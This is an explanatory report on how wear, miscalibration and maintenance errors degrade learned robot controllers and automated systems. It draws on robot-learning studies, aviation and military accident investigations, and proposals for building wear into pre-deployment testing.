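Designing a policy for camera changes works better than waiting for robot models to improve in general. In another simulator, *VersaCamVLA* (2026) compared π0.5, a model from the company Physical Intelligence, with a policy built to accept different camera arrangements. At camera positions missing from the training data, π0.5's score fell by 16 percentage points, compared with 0.8 for the other policy.

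Li and colleagues point out a flaw in the benchmark. Its released version adds the details of each change to the robot's written instruction. This seems to matter little, since π0.5 scored 62.5% on the camera tests with the added details and 63.8% with the proper instruction.

They also tested shifts closer to what a bump or careless refitting might cause. Moving the simulated camera by up to five centimetres and five degrees did not reduce the success rate of a public version of π0.5. Moving it by up to ten centimetres and ten degrees reduced success from 96% to 82.5%. Shifting the base by up to ten centimetres and 15 degrees reduced it to 74%, and combining the camera and base shifts reduced it to 60.5%.

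The standard LIBERO set-up hides about half of the loss from large base shifts, because it gives the policy the robot's true position in the room, which a real robot with a displaced base doesn't have. When Li and colleagues withheld this information, the loss rose from 10.5 to 22 points. A simulator that always supplies true joint angles would hide the effect of a drifting joint sensor in the same way.

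### Real arms, moved and swapped

On a real UR5e industrial arm, the losses were larger. Li and colleagues trained π0.5 on 50 demonstrations of each of four tasks, then ran 80 trials per condition. Success fell from 92.5% to 60% when they moved the camera, to 40% when they moved the base ten centimetres, and to 30% when they did both. It fell further on tasks that allowed less error. Averaged over the three conditions, the robot still put a lemon in a basket 63% of the time, but got toast into a toaster only 28% of the time. After the base was moved, it nearly always reached for the toaster slot's old position.

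Even replacing an arm with another of the same model can make a learned policy fail much more often. Lee and colleagues trained a policy to lift a box onto a desk with a Franka Research 3 arm. It succeeded 98% of the time on that arm and 18% on a second one. One arm dated from 2022 and the other from 2024. Replaying a recorded movement gave an average position error of 6.3 millimetres on the first arm and 32.6 on the second. Wear is one suspected cause, along with manufacturing differences and cable tension, but the experiment can't separate their effects.

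The same team changed the gain, which sets how strongly the arm's motors respond to a position error. With half the original gain, which is roughly how a weakened motor might behave, the success rate fell from 98% to 25%. With one and a half times the original gain, the arm overshot the box every time.

In *Physical Atari*, Javed, Modayil and colleagues (2026) found a similar effect in a robot that plays video games with a real joystick. Policies scored worse on a second, identically built robot in all six games. In Pong, the paddle moved in the right direction but kept narrowly missing the ball.

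Calibration may remove much of this difference. For *VLA-REPLICA* (2026), a newcomer built a copy of a low-cost test station at another site, matched the camera angles and converted the policy's commands to suit the new arm. Success rates were comparable to those on the original station. The test was less demanding because it used only tasks that had gone well on the first station, but it suggests that a policy can still work after a hardware change if someone measures the change and corrects for it.

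### Weakened motors

Research on legged robots and drones concentrates on loss of motor power, nearly always in simulation. Zhang, Wang and Zuo (2026), in *Joint-Health-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Robust Robot Control Under Actuator Degradation*, give every joint a health value *h* between 0 and 1, and calculate

executed command = *h* × intended command.

For their legged robots, the command is a joint's displacement from a default pose, so a health of 0.5 halves the joint's target displacement, however light the load. *Higher-Order Morphology Priors for Quadruped Reinforcement Learning Under Actuator Degradation* (2026) instead lowers each motor's maximum torque, so a weak joint behaves like a new one until a movement needs more torque than the motor can still produce. A worn gearbox may fit neither model, because friction and backlash mostly degrade small movements and reversals,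 which a lower torque limit would not affect.

A few experiments on real machines test failures much more abrupt than wear. In *Learning Fault-Tolerant Locomotion with Adaptive Gait Timing*, Gravina, Rossini and colleagues (2026) trained a 68-kilogram four-legged robot to keep walking after a motor loses power, partly by changing the rhythm of its steps. They tested it on uneven terrain in simulation and on flat ground in reality. Heavy robots are a harder case because they can't make the quick, forceful corrections that often keep small ones from falling.

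In *Real-Time Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Tasks with a Parallel Soft Robot* (2025), researchers buckled half of a soft robot's actuators, or broke them with a bolt cutter, midway through training. The robot ended up balancing almost as well as an undamaged one. It could adjust during the remaining half of its training, whereas most robots in service run a fixed policy.

### Training on varied hardware

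The main remedy is domain randomisation, which varies the simulated hardware during training. At the start of each run, the software picks values for properties such as friction, motor strength, delay or camera angle from ranges that engineers have chosen. Training then favours behaviour that scores well across those ranges.

Training on varied data works well for shifted cameras and seems to sacrifice little performance when the hardware is unchanged. Fei and colleagues retrained a model on more than 20,000 demonstrations from varied scenes, which raised its success rate after camera changes from 55.6% to 92.8%, but only from 21.7% to 30.3% after changes to the starting pose. Li and colleagues trained a policy on artificially shifted views, and it did at least as well as the standard policy on unchanged hardware (88.5% against 84.5%).

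Varying motor strength during training is more likely to make a robot cautious than varying camera angle. One image often reveals a tilted camera, since the whole scene shifts, but one set of joint readings may not reveal a weak motor. When they don't, the controller has to use the same behaviour for strong and weak motors. *Adaptive Outer-Loop Control of Quadrotors via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes randomised training as conservative because it optimises for the worst case.

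A drone whose new motors can lift twice its weight can accelerate sideways at up to √(2² − 1) = 1.7 times gravity without losing height. If wear has cut its thrust by 30%, the limit falls to √(1.4² − 1), or just under 1 times gravity. A controller that can't distinguish new motors from worn ones has to fly every drone as if it were worn, or risk losing height in a hard turn. Randomised training usually optimises the average score, so a policy may do well overall while failing with the weakest motors, depending on how heavily the score penalises a crash.

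Engineers also can't be sure how a robot will behave outside the range of conditions they varied in training. If they trained it with motor strengths of 70% to 100%, its performance at 60% could drop slightly or collapse, and the training scores can't show which. The same goes for any property the simulator leaves out, such as backlash.

### Controllers that estimate the damage

A controller can avoid some of this caution by estimating the hardware's condition while it runs. Zhang and colleagues added a second network that compares the last ten commands with the robot's response to estimate each joint's health. The policy receives these estimates and can shift effort to stronger joints. The team compared this policy with an ordinary one and with one trained on the same weakened joints but without the estimates. In the table, the walking scores are total reward per run, and the arm's score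 is its success rate.

| Simulated robot and task | Ordinary training | Randomised training | With health estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go2 (four legs), flat ground | 12.4 | 18.2 | 36.1 |
| Go2, rough ground | 18.0 | 20.5 | 27.9 |
| Cassie (two legs), flat ground | 14.9 | 16.9 | 52.1 |
| Panda arm, stacking cubes | 12.2% | 11.1% | 27.4% |

The comparison probably overstates the benefit of the estimates somewhat, because removing the second network also removed its ten-step history, and a randomised policy with that history might have done better. The method also didn't always help. On Cassie, it beat the ordinary policy in 84% of the damage conditions.

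The results for drones are similar but less dramatic. In *Reinforcement Learning-based Fault-Tolerant Control for Quadrotor with Online Transformer Adaptation*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025) simulated rotors that had lost some of their effectiveness. Their adaptive controller succeeded in 95% of trials, compared with 86% for earlier adaptive methods, and reduced the typical position error from 15.3 to 12.9 centimetres.

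Lee and colleagues used a much simpler method on their real arms. Their policy outputs the movement it wants, Δ*p*, and a separate formula converts this into a command *u*:

*u* = *W*Δ*p* + *b*.

About a minute of random motion is enough to set the initial values of *W* and *b*. After every step, the software compares the resulting movement with the command it sent and adjusts both values slightly. This raised success on the second arm from 18% to 84% and kept it at 95% or more when the team changed the gain.

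The formula also worked when the box's weight rose from 90 to 530 grams, a change that had cut the ordinary policy's success to zero. It corrects for a heavy load and a weak motor in the same way, without identifying the cause. The robot therefore keeps working while its joints get worse, which helps with the task but not with maintenance. *Physical AI: Concepts, Techniques, and Challenges* (2026) similarly warns against retraining a model every time the robot's behaviour changes, and recommends repairing and recalibrating a loose camera mount instead.

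If the arm appears in a new place in the image, either the camera or the base may have moved, and the two need different corrections. Li and colleagues distinguish them by also comparing the background with an earlier picture of the empty table. Their software then converts the image and the arm's coordinates to match the original set-up. Together with some extra training, this raised average success on the shifted UR5e from 43% to 80%. When they left out the background comparison and attributed every change to the camera, success after large base shifts in simulation was 56%, compared with 63% without any correction.

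A controller also needs a way to reject bad estimates. Li and colleagues discard any estimate that implies the robot's base has risen off the floor or tilted. In 240 simulated tests, these checks caught 23 of 41 badly wrong estimates.

### Months of real wear

No public study appears to have followed a robot with a learned controller through months of measured wear. Most experiments impose a sudden, artificial change, usually in simulation, and hold it constant during each trial. Most benchmarks also last seconds or minutes, according to *Physical AI: A Survey of Models, Learning, Systems, and Open Challenges* (2026), and one of the longer demonstrations it mentions is 13 hours of making espresso.

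*AutoEval* (2025), a set of low-cost WidowX arms that test policies around the clock, comes closest to a long-term record. Researchers ran two policies on three tasks, then repeated the tests two months and about 200 operating hours later. The robots succeeded in 175 of 300 trials the first time and 169 the second, a difference well within what chance could produce. The researchers found light scratches on a drawer but little other ageing. This is encouraging, but 200 hours is only five weeks of single-shift work, and the team had limited the force on each joint to prevent damage.

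Heat had a clearer effect than age. During one 11-hour run, scores were steady for about eight hours and then worsened. The team attributed this to overheating motors and now rests the arms for 20 minutes every six hours.

In early versions of Javed and colleagues' game-playing robot, screws came loose, plastic gears wore down, and the robot's jerky movements wore out the joystick. The team switched to thread-locking glue, metal gears and smoother motion, after which the robot ran for weeks without significant wear. They wanted to build a durable robot, so they fixed these problems without reporting how the game scores changed as the gears wore.

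Other teams also treat wear as a nuisance in their experiments. *CLIFT* lists it among the small differences that can considerably change a task's difficulty, and keeps test conditions the same for every model to limit the effect of these differences. In *ArmnetBench v0.1* (2026), a front camera at one test station was misaligned during the tests of every policy but one. The researchers note that this could have lowered the affected scores, but didn't measure by how much.

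## What have accidents shown about poor upkeep and automatic control?

Accident reports sometimes document a link between a real defect and what the machine did, which the robot experiments do not. Investigators start with a crash and work back through flight data, maintenance logs and interviews to the condition of a single part. The best-documented cases involve automated functions, such as an airliner's trim system, in machines that people were operating, rather than modern autonomous systems. They are still useful because in each case software acted on a bad input before anyone had worked out what was wrong.

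### A Patriot battery that ran too long

The Patriot is a US Army air-defence system whose computer tracks incoming missiles by radar. Its designers expected crews to move it often and run it for only a few hours at each site. In the 1991 Gulf War, crews kept batteries in fixed positions to defend bases and cities against Iraqi Scud missiles. By 25 February, Alpha Battery, which protected the air base at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia, had run for more than 100 hours without a restart, according to GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992).

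The computer's clock counted tenths of a second from start-up, and software converted the count into seconds. In binary, a tenth is an endless fraction (0.000110011…), and the computer's 24-bit registers cut it short. Each tenth therefore came out about 0.000000095 seconds too small. In 100 hours the clock ticks 100 × 3,600 × 10 = 3.6 million times, so the computed time fell behind by

3,600,000 × 0.000000095 = 0.34 seconds.

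The computer tracked a Scud by predicting where it would appear next and processing radar returns only from a window around that point, called the range gate. A clock error moved the window. For a Scud at Mach 5, or about 1,680 metres a second, an error of 0.34 seconds shifts it by roughly 575 metres. GAO's table gives a shift of 687 metres, which implies a speed of about 2,000 metres a second. A steady clock error would normally cancel out, because tracking depends on the time between two detections. This one didn't, which suggests that the software had converted the two times differently, a detail missing from GAO's account.

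On 11 February, two weeks before the accident, the Army received Israeli recordings in which the range gate had shifted by 20% after eight hours of running. Tracking fails at a shift of 50%, and the shift grows in proportion to running time, so the limit was about 20 hours (8 × 50/20). Army officials did not make this calculation. They thought the Israeli experience was unusual and assumed that other crews ran their batteries for shorter periods. They had little data of their own because US commanders feared that external recorders might shut the system down and decided not to use them.

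The officials ordered a software correction and released it on 16 February. On 21 February they warned crews that "very long run times" could shift the range gate, but did not say how long was too long. Alpha Battery must have begun its final run at about that time. Restarting the system would have taken 60 to 90 seconds and reset the clock to zero.

When the Scud arrived, the battery had been past the 20-hour limit for more than three days. The system searched for the missile in the wrong place and didn't find it, so the battery never fired. The Scud hit an Army barracks and killed 28 Americans. The corrected software reached Dhahran the next day. A restart might not have saved the soldiers, because the Patriot could have missed even with accurate tracking.

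The cause was a software error, not wear. The error became dangerous only because the battery ran far longer than its designers had assumed. Restarting the system every few hours would have kept the error harmless. The design in effect relied on regular restarts, but nobody had told crews how often to restart it.

### A repaired sensor on Lion Air flight 610

Lion Air flight 610, a Boeing 737 MAX, crashed into the sea near Jakarta on 29 October 2018, killing all 189 people on board. The aircraft had flown only 895 hours, but one of its sensors was older. The sensor measured angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, using a vane on the side of the fuselage that turns to follow the airflow. The vane had eroded and given false readings on a previous aircraft. In late 2017 a Florida repair firm, Xtra Aerospace, replaced the vane and recalibrated the sensor.

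The firm most likely introduced an error of about 21 degrees during this repair, according to the final report by KNKT, Indonesia's transport accident investigator, *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019). The firm's test instrument had a switch that, in the wrong position, could bias the calibration and then hide the bias in the final test. The firm had no written instructions for the instrument. The evidence is indirect because searchers never identified the sensor in the wreckage. The US Federal Aviation Administration revoked the firm's repair certificate in October 2019, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Boeing Max design and pilot failures blamed for Lion Air crash* (2019).

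Two devices inside the sensor measure the vane's angle and send it to different computers. The switch could have given both devices the same error, and comparing their readings would then have shown no difference.

An engineer in Denpasar, on Bali, fitted the sensor on the evening before the crash to fix a different problem. The original left-hand sensor had a wiring break that appeared intermittently in the cold. The software detected that the data was invalid and showed warning flags on the captain's display in place of speed and altitude. The replacement's readings were 21 degrees too high but otherwise normal, so the software couldn't detect the fault and the flags disappeared.

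The maintenance manual required a test after installation. The engineer didn't have the recommended test fixture and used a permitted alternative, which involves moving the vane to three positions and reading the angles on a computer. Company procedures required a record of the angles, but the engineer made none. The engineer told investigators that the result was satisfactory and supplied photographs as evidence, but KNKT established that they showed a different aircraft. It could not determine whether the engineer had performed the test properly. The method did reveal the error when US investigators and Boeing tried it on a sensor they had deliberately misaligned by 33 degrees.

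The aircraft also lacked an alert that should have exposed the error in flight. Boeing intended the cockpit displays to show the alert when the left and right sensors differed by ten degrees or more for ten seconds. Because of a software mistake, it worked only on aircraft with an optional angle indicator, which about 20% of airlines, not including Lion Air, had chosen. Boeing discovered the mistake in 2017, judged that it didn't affect safety, and scheduled the correction for 2020.

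The new sensor's first flight was from Denpasar to Jakarta on the night before the accident. The crew struggled with the controls for several minutes, then switched off the motor that moves the horizontal tail, and landed safely. They logged the disagreeing speed and altitude readings, but not the stall warning, which had been active throughout the flight, or the switches they had used to regain control. Engineers in Jakarta followed the procedures for the logged problems, none of which tested the angle sensor's readings, and released the aircraft for flight 610.

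On both flights, the pilots were working against MCAS, a function that tilts the horizontal tail to push the nose down when the angle of attack is too high. It acts only when a pilot is flying by hand with the flaps up, and it used only one of the two angle-of-attack sensors on each flight. Boeing first limited each activation to 0.6 degrees of tail movement, but raised the limit to 2.5 degrees after flight tests. The tail can move only 4.2 degrees in that direction, so two uncorrected activations are enough to move it all the way. Boeing's safety assessment assumed that pilots would respond correctly within three seconds. Its engineers discussed repeated activations and judged them no worse than a single one. Its simulator tests for the assessment never used the full 2.5 degrees.

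On flight 610, MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times in the last six and a half minutes. It stopped whenever a pilot moved the tail back with the trim switch, then started again a few seconds later. The captain kept the aircraft under control this way but didn't tell the first officer how much correction it needed. After the captain handed over control, the first officer's corrections were too short. The aircraft hit the sea about a minute later.

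KNKT names nine contributing factors and does not rank them. Three concern upkeep (the calibration, the installation test and the incomplete log entry), and the others concern design, certification, training and the crew's performance. A bad repair set off the accident, but MCAS would probably have tolerated the fault if it had checked one sensor against the other, as Boeing's revised version does. In March 2019 a second 737 MAX crashed, in Ethiopia, after an angle sensor failed.

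### Damp sensors on a B-2 bomber

On 23 February 2008 a B-2 stealth bomber crashed just after taking off from Guam because technicians had calibrated its sensors while some of them were wet. *The Unknown Known* (O'Connor and Lloyd, 2009), a briefing by two NASA safety officials, describes the sequence of events based on the Air Force board's public findings.

The B-2 has 24 sensors that measure air pressure, from which its flight computers calculate height, speed and angle of attack. That morning, three of the sensors were damp. The crew saw a calibration message during their checks, and technicians followed the published procedure, which corrected the three sensors for the effect of the moisture and cleared the message. An hour later, the pilots turned on the sensor heaters, as their checklist required, and the moisture evaporated. The correction was still in place, so the three sensors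 now gave wrong readings.

During a deployment to Guam in 2006, contractor engineers had recommended drying the sensors with the heaters before calibrating them, which prevents this problem. Nobody added the step to the written procedure, and only some technicians learned it. Most supervisors didn't know that the aircraft needed more calibrations in Guam's humidity. Staff regarded a calibration as a harmless adjustment to the altimeter.

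Before take-off, the B-2's altimeter read 136 feet too high, which corresponds to a pressure error of about 0.5% of an atmosphere. An error of that size matters little for height but much more for airspeed, which is calculated from a much smaller pressure difference, about 2.6% of an atmosphere at 130 knots. By a rough calculation, the error would make an aircraft at that speed appear about 11 knots faster than it was. The B-2 combines its sensors in a more complicated way, but the result is close to the 12 knots that investigators found.

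The pilots had two chances to notice the problem. They could have compared the altimeter reading with the airfield's height, but the runway had no sign showing that height. During the take-off run, an air-data caution light came on for several seconds. They continued because the light went out and the display showed more than 100 knots, the speed at which a B-2 crew decides whether to go or stop.

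Immediately after lift-off, the flight computers calculated a negative angle of attack and raised the nose 30 degrees. The heavy, slow aircraft stalled, and the pilots could not recover it. Both ejected, and one was injured. The Air Force lost a $1.4 billion aircraft and changed its procedure so that technicians must turn on the heaters before calibrating.

### A drone's first flight after an engine change

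The U.S. Air Force's *Abbreviated Aircraft Accident Investigation Board Report*, signed in August 2026, describes the 2025 crash of an MQ-9A Reaper, a remotely piloted drone, after a repair that had followed every rule. The Reaper fleet met its readiness goals in most years. The drone's pilot was in South Dakota, but software controlled the fuel flow and made the first attempts to restart the engine when it stopped.

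Technicians had installed a replacement engine in the drone three days before the accident. When Honeywell serviced that engine in April, it replaced the fuel control unit because the old unit's log card was missing. The replacement unit had just been overhauled but probably had a damaged wire inside. The standard inspection doesn't involve removing the unit's top cover, so nobody saw the wire. The drone's maker, General Atomics, knew of other units in which a wire had rubbed against the casing.

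The engine passed its ground tests. Most aircraft types need a check flight after an engine change, but the MQ-9 does not. Nobody told the crew about the engine change.

Almost 19 hours into the flight, a wire on the drone probably wore through and sent a stray voltage to the fuel shut-off valve, which closed. The drone tried to restart its engine five seconds later and again after nearly six minutes. The pilot then tried twice manually. None of these attempts could have worked if the valve was still shut, because no fuel would have reached the engine. The crew landed the drone in open country, where its landing gear collapsed, and the wreck was destroyed on site. Nobody was hurt, and the loss came to $23.6 million.

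The board inferred all this from the drone's data logs without examining the wreckage. Its best evidence is a laboratory test in which General Atomics suddenly closed a valve and reproduced the recorded pattern of fuel flow. Opening the cover would have been a better test than a check flight, which might well have missed the problem because the engine ran normally for much longer than such a flight is likely to last.

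Amazon's MK30 delivery drone is closer to a modern autonomous system, but wear played no known part in its crashes. DroneDJ (2025) reports that a software change made the drones' lidars more sensitive. In rain, the lidars wrongly indicated that the drones were on the ground, and the drones shut off their motors in mid-air. Amazon had removed the metal switches that confirmed a landing on earlier models. Claims Journal's *Amazon Removed Backup Landing Sensors Before Drone Crashes* (2025) reports that Amazon had also written that dust near its Phoenix site could, in extremely rare cases, lead to inaccurate altitude data. Dirt on a sensor could conceivably have caused the same shutdown. Amazon says it now uses several sensor inputs to prevent such accidents.

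### Normal-looking data and incomplete warnings

Maintenance introduced the error on the B-2, and probably did so on the airliner and the Reaper. All three aircraft had undergone maintenance in the days before their accidents. The Patriot battery, by contrast, failed because nobody had intervened.

In the first three cases, the faulty data looked normal. The Patriot's clock was wrong by about one part in a million. Lion Air's sensor responded normally to changes in airflow, but its readings were 21 degrees off. The B-2's sensors had just been calibrated. Each error could be detected only by comparing the data with another source, such as the sensor on the other side of the aircraft or the known height of the airfield. The Reaper was different because its engine data showed no sign of trouble until the wire failed, and then the fault was obvious within seconds.

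Somebody already knew about each problem, but the operators received incomplete information about it or none at all. Patriot crews learned that long running times caused problems but not that the limit was 20 hours. The Jakarta engineers read about the speed and altitude readings but not the stall warning. On Guam, the drying technique spread by word of mouth and did not reach the technicians who needed it.

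The airliner's flight recorder stored the 21-degree difference the night before the accident. An autonomous system could pass on such information better by sending its data to its maintainers after every trip instead of depending on a pilot to describe what happened. A person or a program would still have to examine the data.

An aircraft without a crew could also be less likely to survive the fault. The first Lion Air crew saved the aircraft by turning off MCAS, which was acting on bad data, but this took them about 3 minutes 40 seconds, and MCAS activated 12 times before they did it. Without a crew, the aircraft would have needed software that could recognise that its own angle sensor was wrong.

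### How much accidents can prove

These accidents show that a small maintenance error can pass through automatic control and destroy a machine, but they are poor evidence of how often this happens.

The warnings look clearer in hindsight than they did at the time. Stars and Stripes reported that the Air Force did not blame its staff for failing to make the B-2 drying technique standard. Major General Floyd Carpenter, who led the investigation, said that moisture was infrequent and that calibration typically fixed it, but O'Connor and Lloyd describe it as a daily nuisance on Guam in 2006. On either account, technicians had calibrated damp sensors before and seen the aircraft fly normally, so they had some reason to trust the procedure. The Patriot office changed its software six times during the conflict, so the clock error was one of several problems the office had to deal with.

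Selection bias is a more serious problem, because investigators mostly study the cases that ended badly. Suppose repair shops miscalibrate 1,000 sensors and installation tests catch 990 of them. Of the ten that fly, nine cause only a nuisance and one causes a crash. Investigators of that crash will find that the test missed a bad sensor, even though it caught 99% of them. From the crash alone, they can't tell whether there were 1,000 bad sensors or just one. Similarly, a collection of accidents chosen because they involved poor upkeep can't show how common poor upkeep is among accidents in general.

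The record can also understate the problem, because the physical evidence is often lost. The U.S. Air Force attributed an MQ-9A crash in November 2023 to a mechanical failure in the fuel control unit, but could not determine which part had failed because it had none to examine. In late 2024 the pilot of another MQ-9A ditched it in the sea after its engine failed. Nobody recovered the wreckage, and investigators never established the root cause, Task & Purpose reported. They found no error by the maintenance crews, but maintenance records would not have shown a hidden defect like the Reaper's chafed wire.

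## Why do tests before deployment miss wear, and how can they include it?

Engineers test a new machine mainly to find mistakes in its design, so technicians replace worn parts as soon as they notice them. If a drone lands two metres from its pad during a trial, a bent camera bracket makes it harder to tell whether the software is at fault. The trials therefore measure how the machine performs in good repair, and it may not stay in that condition for long.

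Technicians who maintain test machines also have advantages that fleet technicians often lack. Many work for the manufacturer, have spare parts on hand, and can ask the engineer who wrote a calibration procedure how to carry it out. By contrast, readiness audits found shortages of parts, data and skilled staff across most of the US military's ground vehicle fleets.

Trials can be short for each machine even when the total hours are high. If a team flies 20 drones for 1,000 hours altogether, each drone flies about 50 hours. Propellers that start to lose thrust after 200 hours would still be in good condition when the trial ended.

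Laboratories do expose parts to harsh conditions before delivery. Under MIL-STD-810, the US military's standard for environmental tests, technicians shake equipment, blow dust at it and spray it with salt. They usually check whether the part survives and still meets its own specification. A car's camera can pass a vibration test because its picture is still sharp, even if its bracket has turned by half a degree, enough for the software to misplace distant objects. To find out whether the software still makes good decisions, engineers would have to put the shaken camera back on the car and repeat the driving tests.

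### The MQ-25 prototype

The US Navy came close to relying on test data from a substantially different aircraft while preparing to buy the MQ-25 Stingray, a drone that will refuel other aircraft from carriers. It had planned to decide on production in fiscal year 2023, after an assessment that ran through the first sea trials. Production delays and quality problems at suppliers disrupted that schedule. In December 2022, the Navy changed its criteria so that it could use data from flights between June 2019 and December 2021 of a prototype that Boeing owned and paid for.

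The Pentagon's independent test office, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), judged these data inadequate for the decision. According to DOT&E's *MQ-25® Stingray Carrier Based Unmanned Aerial System (CBUAS)*, the prototype differed from the later design in its internal structure, fuel system, communications and network. Boeing also flew it from its own ground station instead of the Lockheed Martin one planned for the fleet. The Navy had not intended the flights to inform an operational assessment, and nobody from DOT&E observed them.

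DOT&E objected to differences in design, but those differences would also make the prototype a poor guide to wear. Fuel systems leak and structures crack with use, and engineers can't learn where the production aircraft will leak or crack from an aircraft with a different fuel system and structure.

DOT&E wants the Navy to repeat the assessment with aircraft that are not prototypes and to include flights from a carrier. These trials would cause some wear, because catapult launches strain an airframe and salt air corrodes it. But the Navy received the first of these aircraft only in May 2025, so they would still be nearly new. They would not represent the fleet's condition after five years at sea, even if they shared its design.

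### Cuts at the test office

In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered DOT&E to cut its authorised civilian posts from 126 to 30 and to end contractor support within seven days, according to Military Times (2026). His memo projected savings of $300 million a year. The office had 45 posts in January 2026, according to GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026). The unit for land and expeditionary weapons had five posts, down from 19, and the air unit had six, down from 14. The reorganisation also abolished a directorate whose work included emerging technologies.

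DOT&E's oversight list shrank from 265 programmes in fiscal year 2024 to 173 a year later. This overstates the loss of scrutiny, because some of the dropped programmes had finished testing, merged or been cancelled. The gap in oversight is clearer among the Pentagon's fast-track programmes, of which DOT&E oversaw only 15 of about 110 in February 2026. DOT&E officers warned that the armed services could use fast-track routes to avoid tests required by law.

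Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) reported that the remaining officers had to cover more programmes, some in fields they didn't know well. GAO found that they had more work than they could handle. It warned of a higher risk that weapons would reach troops with undocumented shortfalls, but did not identify any that had.

The cuts matter for wear because DOT&E approves operational test plans for major programmes. An officer with too many plans to review has less time to ask how old the test machines are and who maintains them. GAO's published findings don't address wear specifically.

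### A fleet in mixed condition

A simple calculation shows how far a fleet's results can fall below those of new machines. The figures in the table are invented and assume that every drone flies equally often.

| Condition | Share of fleet | Success rate | Failures in 1,000 fleet missions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 60% | 99% | 6 |
| Worn | 30% | 95% | 15 |
| Badly worn | 10% | 70% | 30 |
| Whole fleet | 100% | 94.9% | 51 |

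The fleet's success rate is the average of the three rates, weighted by share:

0.6 × 0.99 + 0.3 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.70 = 0.949.

Based on tests of new drones, the operator would expect ten failures in 1,000 missions. The fleet actually has 51, and the 10% of drones that are badly worn cause nearly 60% of them. Grounding those drones would lower the fleet's failure rate to about 23 in 1,000 missions.

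Running more trials on new drones doesn't show how often worn ones will fail. Suppose a team runs 300 independent trials without a failure. If the true failure rate were 1%, the chance of seeing no failures would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. The team can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is below about 1%, but only for drones in the same condition as those it tested. Badly worn drones from the same fleet would fail about 90 times in 300 trials.

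Testing a few drones from the field is better than testing only new ones, but a small sample can miss the badly worn drones. If 10% of the fleet is badly worn, a random sample of ten has a 35% probability (0.9¹⁰) of including none of them. It is more reliable to test drones in each condition separately and then weight the results by each condition's share of the fleet.

### Building wear into a test programme

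To estimate those shares, an operator can recall a random sample of drones and measure each one's camera angles, battery capacity and propeller thrust. Drones that come in for repair are not a random sample, because they probably have more visible damage than the rest of the fleet and don't include drones with unnoticed errors.

The sample also has to be fairly large. If six of 60 recalled drones are badly worn, the true share of the fleet that is badly worn could plausibly be from 4% to 20%. If the worn share is held at 30%, the success rates in the table then give a fleet failure rate between 3.4% and 8%.

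A new design has no used machines to recall for testing. Its maker can start with records from a similar older model, then fly a few early units much more than the others so that they wear out first. Problems on these units would give the maker some warning before the rest of the fleet has flown as much.

Engineers can then define a few severity levels for each part. The best basis for a level is how much the wear changes the signal or the movement, because visible damage can be misleading. "The window passes 80% of the light" is a more useful definition than "medium scratches", since a technician can measure it on an old car and reproduce it on a test car.

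Laboratories can produce worn parts in advance through artificial ageing, for example by heating them. The standard formula for how much faster a part ages at temperature *T*₂ than at *T*₁, both in kelvins, is

exp[(*E*/*k*)(1/*T*₁ − 1/*T*₂)],

where *E* is the activation energy, a measure of how strongly the reaction depends on temperature, and *k* is Boltzmann's constant. If the activation energy is 0.7 electronvolts, 1,000 hours at 65 °C are equivalent to about 2.9 years at 25 °C. If it is 0.5, they are equivalent to only 1.1 years. A part usually ages through several reactions with different activation energies, so a single "equivalent age" can be far from the truth.

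Technicians can reproduce mechanical wear by sandblasting windows, shaking mounts and repeating hard landings. Too much stress may cause failures that would never occur in service, such as a melted seal. Tests that apply too little may miss real failures, which was a weakness of Sea-Bird's low-pressure screening of salinity cells.

Testers then have to put the aged parts back into a complete machine and should repeat the missions it flew or drove when new. Some of these trials should include several worn parts at once, because combined changes can do more harm than expected from their separate effects, as Fei and colleagues found with a simulated robot.

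Ten parts with four severity levels each can combine in 4¹⁰ ways, or just over a million. Testing every pair of levels from two different parts is much more manageable. There are 720 such pairs, and a single test of all ten parts covers 45 of them, so a few dozen well-chosen tests can include every pair. These tests might still miss a problem that appears only when three parts are worn. To help catch such problems, testers can use the survey of used machines to identify combinations that often occur together, such as a pitted window and a clogged fan on cars from a dusty city.

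Much of this work has to be done in simulation, and engineers then need to compare the simulations with real machines. DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) states that testing every combat scenario live is not feasible and calls for simulations to be checked continuously against physical tests. The office also plans to use sustainment data in its evaluations, and these data could show how equipment performs as it ages.

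In December 2025, GAO recommended that the Pentagon's test policies require repeated testing during development, including with digital twins, which are computer models that engineers update with data from a real machine. A digital twin would help with wear only if its data included the condition of the machine's parts as well as the design.

The final step is to check the predicted failure rate against field records. If the table's figures are right, the fleet should fail about 102 times in 2,000 missions. A small difference would be normal, but 180 failures would mean that the survey missed some badly worn drones, that the trials were too easy, or that something other than wear is causing failures. Comparing failure rates by condition would help to tell these explanations apart.

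### Injecting faults into recorded data

Fault injection means deliberately introducing an error to see how a system responds. It takes little effort in software, because engineers can replay one recorded drive with hundreds of different faults. In November 2026, Possenti and colleagues released an open-source toolkit with 94 fault injection routines for vehicle sensors: 41 for cameras, 27 for lidar and 26 for radar.

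The toolkit follows a taxonomy that sorts faults by origin:

- Hardware faults include dead pixels and a laser that has lost power.
- Environmental faults include fog and interference from other signals.
- Calibration faults include a sensor that no longer points where the software assumes.
- Software faults include errors in the sensor's own image or signal processing.
- Synergistic faults arise when several problems interact.

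For each fault, the taxonomy gives the mechanism, the visible effect and the part of the sensor involved. This is useful because different faults can look alike in the data. A lidar may record fewer points because its laser is ageing or because its window is dirty, and only the ageing laser requires a new part.

The toolkit lets a user choose a fault, one of four severity levels, and the stretches of consecutive frames in which the fault appears. The schedule is reproducible, so engineers can test two versions of their software on the same faults. The toolkit also labels each frame with the category of fault, the affected part and the severity. The labels show when each fault begins, so engineers can measure how long a self-monitor takes to detect it.

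Earlier tools were narrower. Some covered one kind of sensor, others covered cameras and lidar but not radar, and several injected faults into the driving software as a whole. Possenti and colleagues also note that developers train most diagnostic software on data that mostly shows bad weather and includes few real hardware faults.

The new toolkit doesn't fill that last gap, because its faults are synthetic too. Its routines imitate a fault's effect on the data without modelling the physical process behind it. An engineer can use it to blur an image, but not to find out how many years of road grit would cause that much blur. The four severity levels therefore need to be matched to measurements from used cars before anyone can treat them as stages of wear.

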